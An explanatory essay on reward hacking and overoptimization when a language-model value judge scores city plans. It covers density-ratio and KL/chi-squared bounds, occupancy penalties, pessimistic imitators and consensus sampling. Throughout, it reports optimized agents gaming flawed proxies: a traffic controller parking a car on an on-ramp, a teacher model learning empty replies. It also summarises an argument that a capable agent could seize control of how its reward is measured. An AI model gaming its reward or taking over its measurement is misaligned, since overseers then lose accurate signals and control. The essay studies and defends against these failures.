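# Keeping optimized plans within the region where a value judge was validated

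## What it means to validate a value judge on a region

A value judge is a model, usually a language model, that scores a plan to estimate its true value. True value here means people's idealized approval, which is how far they would endorse the plan if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about it carefully. Nobody can observe idealized approval directly, so a score that tracked it would be useful. A city or company could use a search procedure to propose thousands of plans, have the judge score them all, and keep the best.

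People can check a value judge only on plans they understand, but a strong search tends to produce other kinds of plans. Because any judge makes errors, the highest-scoring plans among a great many candidates include both good plans and plans the judge overrates. A search for high scores therefore also selects for errors in a plan's favor. Researchers call exploiting these errors reward hacking, and they call it overoptimization when the judge's score keeps rising while true value falls. Several methods from machine learning and AI safety keep the search close to the kinds of plans on which people checked the judge. All of them depend on how well accuracy measured on one set of plans carries over to another.

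### A judge for city plans

Some urban planning systems already work roughly this way. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replanned districts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid by choosing a use, such as school, park or office, for each of the 34, 52 or 57 areas in a district. Language models played residents, developers and government, and rated the land uses in each plan from "poor" to "excellent" to give a satisfaction score. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial which choices earn reward, for 5,000 episodes per district to raise the sum of this score and four computed scores for services, ecology, economy and equity. In Beijing, the satisfaction score rose from 0.51 for the existing layout to 0.74.

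Yong and colleagues tested how stable the simulated ratings were and found that grades in words varied less than scores on a continuous scale. A stable rating can still be wrong, and only a comparison with people's own judgments would show whether it is. With eight possible uses for each of 34 areas, there are up to 8³⁴ plans, about 5 × 10³⁰, before the system's siting rules exclude some. People could judge only a tiny fraction of these, but the search may pick any plan the rules allow.

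Another planning system, *LiPUP-MA* (2024), uses feedback differently. A language model scores each resident's satisfaction from a simulated daily routine, and the system tries out revisions to the plan and undoes those it rejects. Both systems estimate how satisfied people would be with a plan today. A value judge has the harder task of estimating whether well-informed people would approve of the plan after hearing the objections and taking their time.

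### Labels for familiar plans and for novel ones

An evaluator can check the judge on ordinary city plans by sampling some of them (a tram line, a denser housing code, a park on a disused rail yard), briefing a panel of residents on each, letting the panel deliberate, and recording how much its members approve. The panel's verdict is an imperfect substitute for ideal reflection, but it gives the evaluator a label to compare with the judge's score. For plans like the tram line, the evaluator can also draw on the opinions of residents in cities that have already built one.

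Comparisons with real people catch errors. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reported that AI-simulated respondents estimated the public mood poorly and did especially badly for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reported that they also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 language models as survey respondents. On a composite score of statistical fidelity, the best model reached 0.81, about the same as a statistical baseline fitted to other respondents (0.82) and below the real answers of the same people (0.89). Getting these discouraging results required asking real people and comparing their answers with the simulated ones.

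Accuracy also tends to fall as questions become less familiar. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on voting intention for Congress, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or lower-profile questions. Their report comes from a survey firm, which has a commercial interest in human respondents. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models mirrored people in clear-cut cases, showed uncertainty or exaggerated bias in complex ones, and failed to apply rules flexibly in novel contexts.

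The sharpest demonstration comes from Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 moral scenarios from published studies and changed a few words in each so that the meaning shifted. Then 374 people and four language models rated the behavior from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). On the original wording, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the altered wording the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Three of the pairs show how:

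| Original scenario, then altered version | People's mean rating | GPT-4o-mini's mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, then rightfully convicted ones | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him, then to shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Keeping a wife from leaving home or seeing others, then from leaving earth or meeting aliens | −3.00, then −0.06 | −3.98, then −3.67 |

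All four models are now old, and current ones may well read the altered words correctly. Their results still show that near-perfect agreement on known scenarios does not rule out failure on scenarios that differ by a few words.

People also disagreed more about the altered version of the aliens scenario than about the original. The standard deviation of their ratings rose from 1.65 to 2.47 on a scale eight points wide, which is wide disagreement given a mean near zero. A strange enough case makes the label itself uncertain, as well as the judge's estimate of it.

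Radically novel outcomes may have no agreed label at all. Suppose the search proposes a city whose residents have agreed to alter their own desires so that they no longer want privacy. No one has lived in such a city, and informed people would disagree about the plan, what information would settle it, and what kind of reflection should count. Asking the residents afterwards would not help much, because the plan itself would have produced their approval. The judge may still be right about the city, but without an agreed label to compare its score with, nobody can measure its error there, however large the budget for panels.

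### Measuring the distance from familiar plans

The reference distribution p₀(y) is the probability distribution over familiar plans y from which the evaluator draws the test plans. Sources also call it the base policy or reference policy. The optimized distribution p₁(y) is the one plans come from once the search has shifted toward high scores. The validated region consists of the plans that p₀ makes reasonably likely, where evaluators have measured the judge's average error. This region has no sharp edge, and the practical question is how far p₁ has moved from p₀.

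The basic unit of that distance is the density ratio of a plan,

w(y) = p₁(y) / p₀(y),

which is how many times likelier the plan is under the optimized distribution than under the reference. If a plan used to turn up once in 100,000 draws and now turns up once in 100, its density ratio is 1,000. Three summary measures build on it. In the formulas, E₀ and E₁ stand for averages over plans drawn from p₀ and from p₁.

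- The coverage coefficient, C = E₁[w(y)], is the average density ratio over plans drawn from the optimized distribution. A value of 1 means no departure from the reference.
- The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), KL = E₁[log w(y)], is the average natural logarithm of the density ratio over the same plans. Its unit is the nat.
- The chi-squared divergence, χ² = ½ E₀[(w(y) − 1)²], grows with the square of the density ratio.

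Chi-squared divergence and the coverage coefficient C determine each other. Expanding the square gives E₀[w²] − 2E₀[w] + 1. E₀[w] is 1 because p₁ sums to 1, and E₀[w²] equals C, as the derivation below shows. So χ² = (C − 1)/2.

If a search returns only plans from one quarter of the reference distribution and keeps their relative odds unchanged, each of these plans becomes four times as likely. This gives C = 4, KL = log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats and χ² = 1.5.

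KL divergence can also be small when C is large. Suppose a plan has a reference probability of one in a million, and a search returns it 1 percent of the time and otherwise draws from the reference. That plan's density ratio is 10,000. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio, which is 9.2, so it comes to only about 0.08 nats, while C is about 101. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) state that KL is never more than twice χ², but that a small KL does not guarantee a small χ². They add that χ², unlike KL, measures how far the accuracy of a judge trained on reference plans transfers to a new distribution.

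If a search always returns the same plan y, then C = 1/p₀(y), which is infinite if the reference never produces y. In a space of 10³⁰ land-use maps, even an ordinary map has a tiny probability, so C would be very large. To avoid this, either the search must keep some randomness or the reference must assign probabilities to kinds of plans instead of individual plans.

### How measured error carries over

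Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a language model against a reward model (a judge fitted to people's comparisons of its answers). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), attributes reward hacking to two familiar problems. The first is misspecification, meaning that the learned reward differs from the true utility. The second is distribution shift. Developers fit and test the reward model on one distribution of answers, but optimization produces another, which includes answers that were rare or absent in the original data. Accurate predictions on the original distribution don't guarantee accurate predictions on the new one. The result depends on the reward model's error on the answers the optimizer selects, and optimization can concentrate on exactly the answers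 where the reward model errs. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough to ensure a good result.

A short inequality quantifies the shift. Let J(y) be the judge's score for plan y, V(y) the plan's true value, and Δ(y) = |J(y) − V(y)| the absolute error. The evaluator has measured the mean squared error on reference plans, ε² = E₀[Δ²], but does not know E₁[Δ], the expected absolute error on the plans that the search returns.

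1. Write the unknown as a sum and multiply and divide each term by p₀(y). This gives E₁[Δ] = Σ p₁(y)Δ(y) = Σ p₀(y)w(y)Δ(y) = E₀[wΔ]. An average over optimized plans has become a weighted average over reference plans. The step requires that p₀ give some probability to every plan the search can return.
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares: E₀[wΔ] ≤ √E₀[w²] × √E₀[Δ²].
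3. Simplify the first factor. E₀[w²] = Σ p₀(y) × (p₁(y)/p₀(y))² = Σ p₁(y) × p₁(y)/p₀(y) = E₁[w] = C.
4. The second factor is ε. Therefore E₁[Δ] ≤ √(C × ε²).

Statisticians call this a change of measure. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis of answer selection on it and proves that, in the worst case, no selection method avoids a loss of this order.

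Suppose, for example, that scores and true values run from 0 to 1 and that the judge has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on reference plans, so ε² = 0.01. The KL column below assumes a search restricted to a fixed share of the reference distribution.

| Share of the reference the search keeps | C | χ² | KL (nats) | Largest possible expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
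| 25% | 4 | 1.5 | 1.39 | 0.2 |
| 4% | 25 | 12 | 3.22 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 49.5 | 4.61 | 1.0 |

If the returned plans average 0.9 on the judge's scale and C = 4, their true value averages at least 0.7. At C = 100 the allowed error is 1.0, the whole width of the scale, so the bound guarantees nothing. If a better judge halves ε, C can be four times as large for the same allowed error.

The bound in the last row can actually be reached. A judge with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 might be slightly off everywhere, or it might be perfect on 99 percent of reference plans and wrong by a full point on the remaining 1 percent, since 0.01 × 1² = 0.01 = 0.1². If it scores those misjudged plans at the top of the scale, a search that keeps the top-scoring 1 percent may return only those plans, and its expected error is then exactly 1.0. If the judge's errors were unrelated to its scores, the same search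 would have an expected error far below the bound. Selecting by score makes the bad case more likely than it would be by chance.

### What an average check misses

The inequality takes ε² as known, but evaluators can only estimate it from a finite sample, which can miss the errors that a search exploits. For example, suppose a plan has a reference probability of one in a million, and the judge gives it 1 when its true value is 0. This error raises the mean squared error only from 0.01 to 0.010001. A test set of 1,000 plans has about a one in a thousand chance of including the plan. To have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once, evaluators would need about three million test plans, each judged carefully by informed people.

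A search is not limited in this way, because scoring a plan with a model takes little compute. A procedure that draws a million plans from the reference and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63 percent chance of drawing the bad plan, and if no other plan scores as high, it returns the bad plan whenever it draws it. A search that always returned the bad plan would have C = 1,000,000. If the judge were perfect on every other plan, ε would be only 0.001, and the bound would be √(1,000,000 × 0.000001) = 1.0, which is the true error. The inequality holds, but no one could have predicted this failure from the average error alone.

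More data of the same kind may not remove the ambiguity either. In one of their proofs, Huang and colleagues consider a dataset of n comparisons and two answers that each have a reference probability of 1/(2n). There is at least a 6 percent chance that neither answer appears in the data. When that happens, a reward function that rates the first answer perfect and the second worthless fits the data exactly as well as one that does the reverse. The example works for any n, because some answers can always be rare enough to go unseen.

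A guarantee for every plan would be much stronger. If the judge's error were below 0.1 on every possible plan, no search could push the expected error above 0.1, whatever its C. But a random sample can only support statements about averages and frequencies, not about every plan. For instance, a mean squared error of 0.01 implies that the judge is wrong by half a point or more on at most 4 percent of reference plans, but it doesn't identify those plans.

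The choice of statistic can also hide disagreement. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) cites a preregistered study in which the average ratings of models and people correlated almost perfectly, although the model ratings differed from the human means on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range. Correlation cannot stand in for ε² because it measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together and ignores a constant gap between them. In the paper's own experiment, on judgments of whistleblowers, models broadly reproduced people's verdicts but attributed more prosocial and less hostile motives to the whistleblower. When models and people agree for different reasons, their agreement is weak evidence that they will agree on a new kind of case, where those reasons may lead to different verdicts.

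Keeping a search within the validated region therefore takes several steps. Evaluators first choose the reference distribution, because ε², C and the region itself all depend on it. They then choose the kind of limit, which may penalize KL divergence, draw at random from the top-scoring familiar plans (a quantilizer), or lower the score wherever the judge is uncertain (pessimism). They also set the limit's strength, which they should tie to the measured error. Next, they run audits, which have to include the plans that the search returns, since a random sample of familiar plans will miss the rare overrated one. If the audits go well, evaluators can gather labels on somewhat less familiar plans and extend the region. Finally, they count the good plans that the limit kept the search from reaching.

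## Choosing the reference plans and what must stay familiar

Every limit on optimization compares the search with a reference distribution, so the limit can be only as good as that reference. A search can stay close to a reference that includes reckless plans and still return a reckless plan, while a reference with only a few cautious plans can leave the search little useful to find. Evaluators also have to decide whether to compare the plans' wording, their actions or the cities they produce, because a plan with familiar wording or actions may still produce a city unlike any seen before.

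### Where familiar plans come from

The most direct reference is a record of what people have done, such as every plan that a country's cities adopted over the past fifty years. Records describe real events, so evaluators can compare the judge's scores with what happened and with how residents felt about it later. But a record is a finite list, so it gives zero probability to any plan that isn't on it, even one that differs from a recorded plan by a single bus stop. Evaluators therefore have to group plans into kinds, or fit a model that gives some probability to plans similar to the recorded ones.

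Researchers fit such a model by training it to predict what people did in each situation, which is called behavioral cloning. The resulting imitator can produce as many sample plans as evaluators want to test, and it gives a probability for any plan the search proposes. However, it only estimates what people would do. It gives some probability to actions that no one in the records would take, and a search can seek those actions out.

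A pretrained language model has learned to predict text but has had no further training in how to answer. It is an inexpensive imitator that can write a plan for almost any city. The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). But the model's training text includes satire, fraud and bad advice along with competent plans, so a high probability only means that such text is common. Developers usually train the model further on good example answers before they use it as a reference.

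Plans that a council or a citizens' panel has already approved come with a human verdict, which is close to the label the judge should predict. But there are few of them, and they provide little evidence of how the judge scores plans that deserved rejection. A judge that gave every plan 0.8 would look accurate on a set of approved plans whose true values all lie near 0.8. Approvals also reflect any moral errors in present practice.

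Researchers often combine these sources. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) built a reference policy for each of five simulated tasks. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a pandemic task, they trained a policy to imitate a mix of hand-written lockdown strategies and strategies that governments had used. For an insulin task, they imitated a controller that the simulator's designers had tuned, and for a traffic task, they imitated a standard model of how people drive. The chatbot reference was a language model trained further on example answers. For a small grid world, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made one action in ten random, which left room for improvement.

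### Familiar words, actions and outcomes

Wording is the easiest thing to compare with a language model, because the model already gives a probability for every text, but it is a poor guide to content. A disastrous plan in standard municipal prose can have a much higher probability than a sensible plan in an odd format. Changing "repair the flood barrier" to "remove the flood barrier" adds only log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of KL divergence if the reference model gives "remove" a 1 percent chance at that point. Schröder and colleagues found that edits this small could reverse people's moral ratings while language models' ratings hardly changed, so the judge may miss the change too.

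The evaluators could compare plans by their actions, regardless of wording. They would list the steps a city takes, such as granting a permit or closing a road, and limit how far the odds of each step depart from what planners usually do in the same situation. However, this limit doesn't account for effects that accumulate across steps. Each of a thousand permits to build on a flood plain may look ordinary, but together they leave the floodwater with nowhere to go.

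A limit on resulting states would exclude the flooded city, because few reference plans lead there. But to apply the limit, evaluators have to know where a plan leads. This is easy in a simulator or a game. For a real city they need a forecast, and forecasts tend to be least reliable for the unfamiliar states that the limit should exclude.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with their insulin task, in which a program doses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy takes similar actions, but the shortfalls add up and leave the patient's typical glucose level far outside the healthy range.

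### Counting how often each state occurs

To compare states, researchers use the occupancy measure of a policy, which records how often the policy reaches each state s and takes each action a there:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count less. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution, and the density ratio, C, KL and χ² apply to it unchanged. The policy's average reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of μ(s, a) times the reward.

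The two comparisons can diverge widely. Suppose a district starts in good repair, and each month the city may make a decision that sends it into permanent decline. The chance of this is 1 percent under the reference policy and 2 percent under the optimized one, and γ is 0.99. In any month when the district is in good repair, the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is only 0.004 nats. But the share of the occupancy measure in good repair falls from 50 percent under the reference policy to 34 percent under the optimized one. If the monthly chances were 0.1 and 0.2 percent and γ were 0.999, the monthly KL divergence would be a tenth as large, and the share would still fall from a half to a third.

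Laidlaw and colleagues use a case of this form to prove that, for any penalty on the average difference between action distributions, there is a task in which a policy beats the reference on the penalized score but does worse on the true reward. This holds for KL, χ² or any other measure from the same broad family, and whatever increasing function is applied to the penalty.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, both comparisons give the same number, because the prompt is the only state and the answer is the only action. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two KL divergences also agree, up to a constant factor, if each token counts as a separate action, because exactly one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They no longer agree when a model holds long conversations or uses tools, because the world then responds in ways that the model's own text doesn't determine. The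 same problem arises when a judge scores plans for a city.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues call a score a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A value judge that is fairly accurate on familiar plans is a correlated proxy, no matter how wrong it is about unfamiliar ones.

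In the traffic task, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under normal human driving, so average speed looks like a good proxy. But a program that controlled some of the cars to maximize average speed permanently stopped one of them on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flowed freely, while the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrived.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let J₀ and V₀ be the average score and average true value under the reference policy, and J₁ and V₁ the same averages under the optimized policy. Let σ_J and σ_V be the standard deviations of score and true value under the reference. If the optimized policy never enters a state or takes an action that the reference never does, then

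(V₁ − V₀)/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [ (J₁ − J₀)/σ_J − √((1 − r²)(C − 1)) ],

where C is the coverage coefficient of the occupancy measures. The proof uses the same change of measure as the bound on expected error:

1. Rescale score and true value so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. Let D be the rescaled score minus r times the rescaled true value.
2. Under the reference, D has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
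3. Because D averages 0 under the reference, its average under the optimized policy is E₀[(w − 1)D]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(E₀[(w − 1)²] × (1 − r²)) = √((C − 1)(1 − r²)).
4. Write out D and rearrange.

Evaluators can calculate a lower bound on r from the error they have already measured. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the mean squared error is at most a fraction e of the variance of true values, r is at least 1 − e. For example, if a judge's mean squared error is 0.01 and the plans' true values have a standard deviation of 0.2, then e = 0.01/0.2² = 0.25, so r is at least 0.75.

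The table applies the formula to a search that keeps only the top-scoring share of the reference distribution, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Gains are in standard deviations.

| Share kept | C | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true value, r = 0.9 | Guaranteed gain, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1.27 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 4% | 25 | 2.15 | 0.02 | none |
| 1% | 100 | 2.67 | none | none |

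As selection gets stricter, the score rises but the guarantee shrinks to zero because, like the earlier bound on expected error, it has to cover the worst case. Strict selection can still raise true value. If scores and true values followed a joint normal distribution with r = 0.9, keeping the top 1 percent would raise the average true value by 2.4 standard deviations.

If the right-hand side is positive, true value has risen, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a search can find a policy that makes it positive. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks in which some policy beats the reference on both score and true reward, yet the right-hand side never rises above zero.

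### Results in five simulated tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies with penalties on action distributions and with penalties on occupancy measures, using both KL and χ². The table gives the median true reward in each task across five training runs with the best penalty strength. Higher numbers are better.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Reference policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
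|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands): rewards speed, not short commutes | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic: leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands): puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid world: counts tomatoes that only look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
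| Chatbot: small reward model in place of a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy performed far worse than its reference. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalizing differences from the reference policy's actions prevented the collapse but brought no real gain over the reference. A penalty weak enough to allow improvement also allowed hacking. Penalizing differences in occupancy achieved about 86 percent of the gain from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only about 21 percent in the pandemic task.

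The χ² penalty usually did as well as the KL penalty or better, and its results varied less between runs. In the chatbot task, a GPT-4o-mini grader preferred the trained model's answers to the reference model's 52 to 54 percent of the time across runs with χ². With KL the range was 12 to 54 percent, because one KL run ended in reward hacking. KL penalizes very unlikely answers less, because it uses only the logarithm of the density ratio. The chatbot results come from a small model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the "true" reward was only a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues left the last cell empty because enough optimization could hack that larger model too.

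*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a real evaluator would not have. The method also depends on an estimated density ratio, because occupancy measures can't be computed exactly in a large task. A second network learns to distinguish states reached by the optimized policy from states reached by the reference, and its output gives the ratio. Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the original code trained this network too little, so some policies still spent time in states that the reference never visits. More training reduced that time considerably. In the pandemic and glucose tasks the network flagged no such states, and they could not tell whether there were none or the network had missed them.

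A penalty for departing from the reference policy can fail when the hack is more familiar than the improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether any strength of occupancy penalty could work in four grid worlds. In each, they compared a safe reference policy, a policy that hacks the reward, and a good policy trained on the true reward. A workable penalty has to rank the good policy above the other two. No penalty strength can do this if the hacking policy scores higher than the good one before the penalty and is at least as close to the reference, because increasing the penalty then lowers the good policy's score at least as much as the hacking policy's.

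They ran ten training seeds for each of 16 combinations of task, divergence and way of choosing actions. No seed had a workable penalty strength in 9 of the combinations, and all ten seeds had one in only 2. Their own method drops the reference policy and rejects any new experience if learning from it would lead to behavior that the current value estimate scores lower. It avoided hacking in all four worlds, but it needs a starting set of experiences free of hacking, so it still depends on someone choosing good familiar examples. The reference for a value judge should therefore already contain some plans of the kind people hope to find. If it contains only today's roads, a limit strict enough to exclude a dangerous new road scheme may also exclude a good tram network.

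### Close to the imitator but far from the person

Most references in use imitate people, and a limit on KL divergence from the reference is meant to keep the search close to what those people would do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit does not ensure this. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the search can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the people, while the search is still far from the people.

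In their example, a trusted person always lays a coin tails up. An imitator that has seen only some of the person's choices can't exclude heads, and gives it a probability of 1 in 200. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator is −log(199/200), or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is excellent. An optimized policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it shows heads once in 200 times and the person never does.

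Training an imitator makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but it does not control the divergence from the optimized policy to the person, which is what safety depends on. An optimizer can also amplify the imitator's error. A policy that always shows heads would be only log 200 ≈ 5.3 nats from the imitator, well within the limits that Cohen and colleagues later tested.

### After an unprecedented event

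Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that the gap can persist however much data the imitator has. The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the person's behavior. The imitator gives each program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more, then reweights all programs by how well they predicted the person's recorded actions. This method is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can run it exactly, but it serves as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

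Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the city's population passing one million. Once E occurs, there is a policy that gets almost the highest reward possible and still has a small KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its run. The proof builds this policy as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the person's actions. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to pursuing the reward.
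2. The second program needs some extra code to recognize E, compute the reward and search for a policy that reaches a chosen level of reward. Call the length of this code Δ bits. The second program then starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
3. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of past data can change their relative weights.
4. The same holds for every program in the mixture. When E arrives, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts a switch to pursuing the reward. A policy that makes the switch has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ × log 2 nats.

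For instance, if the switch takes 30 bits to describe, the divergence is at most 21 nats, however long the policy then runs. The policy can also copy the imitator until E occurs, which adds no divergence and leaves its whole allowance for afterwards.

This bound does not include the number of recorded human actions. More data helps only because, once simple events have occurred, the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so this effect is extremely weak. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

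Cohen and colleagues argue that a policy with near-maximal reward is harmful, but the theorem itself does not say this. Their argument is that with a flawed reward, a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of how people measure it. The equivalent for a judge of city plans would be a plan that changes what the judge sees instead of improving the city.

Switching from KL to another measure could make things worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the person. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

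### The teacher who stopped replying

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from late 2023. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student, and untuned Mixtral wrote the student's lines. A second model rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these ratings over a 256-token conversation. The reference for the teacher was also untuned Mixtral, and the network's design limited the KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

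When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to do the same, and an empty reply gets a neutral reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it gave empty replies less reliably. In both cases, most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After those, Mixtral also predicted empty replies, so further ones added almost no divergence.

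A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the reference does in one of every e¹⁰ (about 22,000) conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real teachers than from the model imitating them, as in the coin example.

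GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First teacher judged better | First teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against untuned Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against untuned Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Optimization made the teacher worse than its reference, and the larger budget made it worse still. The experiment had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. Another limitation is that the grader was itself a language model. When they doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total budget, which halved the divergence per token, the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. They advise developers to limit the total divergence of a whole run instead of the average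 per token.

One step of the theory remains untested. The theorem relies on the claim that policies with near-maximal reward are simple to describe because a short program can search for them. Silence was probably the best available strategy, but it is simple for other reasons. The experiment supports the rest of the argument, because the imitator allowed simple behavior that people would hardly ever show, and the optimizer exploited it.

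### An imitator that asks for help

To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues change the reference to the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models of the person. The pessimistic one keeps only the plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the models disagree, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do.

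Suppose three plausible models predict what a city's planners will do with an old bridge:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair it | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Widen it | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Demolish it | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the planners | | | | 0.11 |

Averaging the models equally would give demolition a probability of 0.02, so always demolishing the bridge would be only log 50 ≈ 3.9 nats from the reference. Under the pessimistic imitator the distance is infinite, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the planners demolishing it.

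A parameter α sets which models count as plausible. The imitator ranks the models by their current weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the correct model, the correct model always stays in the plausible set with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. So the KL divergence from any policy to the imitator is at least as large as the divergence from that policy to the person. A policy held within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. An ordinary imitator cannot guarantee this, as the coin example showed.

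The guarantee holds only if the candidate models include the correct description of the person from the start. It also covers only actions the person would be unlikely to take. If planners regularly approve a harmful kind of road, the pessimistic imitator may allow it too.

The imitator asks for help less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over an infinite run, so the probabilities fall toward zero. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models of the agent's taste. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. Clients wanted a recommendation in only three of every eight steps, so it asked in about 4 percent of those steps. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

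That example is tiny, and the method's main drawback is the computation it requires. Nobody knows how to find the lowest probability across all plausible models of a person when the models are as rich as a modern language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their remedy. They suggest a small set of separately trained models as a first step, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the set might leave out a plausible model that matters. People must also stay available to answer questions. If the plausible models disagree about everything, no policy is close to the imitator and the optimizer can only ask questions.

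The last drawback is limited performance. Cohen and colleagues write that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance", only a roadmap to decently superhuman results that are not catastrophic. An earlier paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), showed that a pessimistic agent that can defer to a human mentor eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, but it gave only informal arguments that the agent would do much better.

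*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that runs on existing models. It uses k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, but it doesn't require identifying them. It draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and finds the probability each of the k models assigns to that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it returns nothing. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. If those models produce a harmful plan once in a million times and R is 10, the combined system does so at most once in 100,000.

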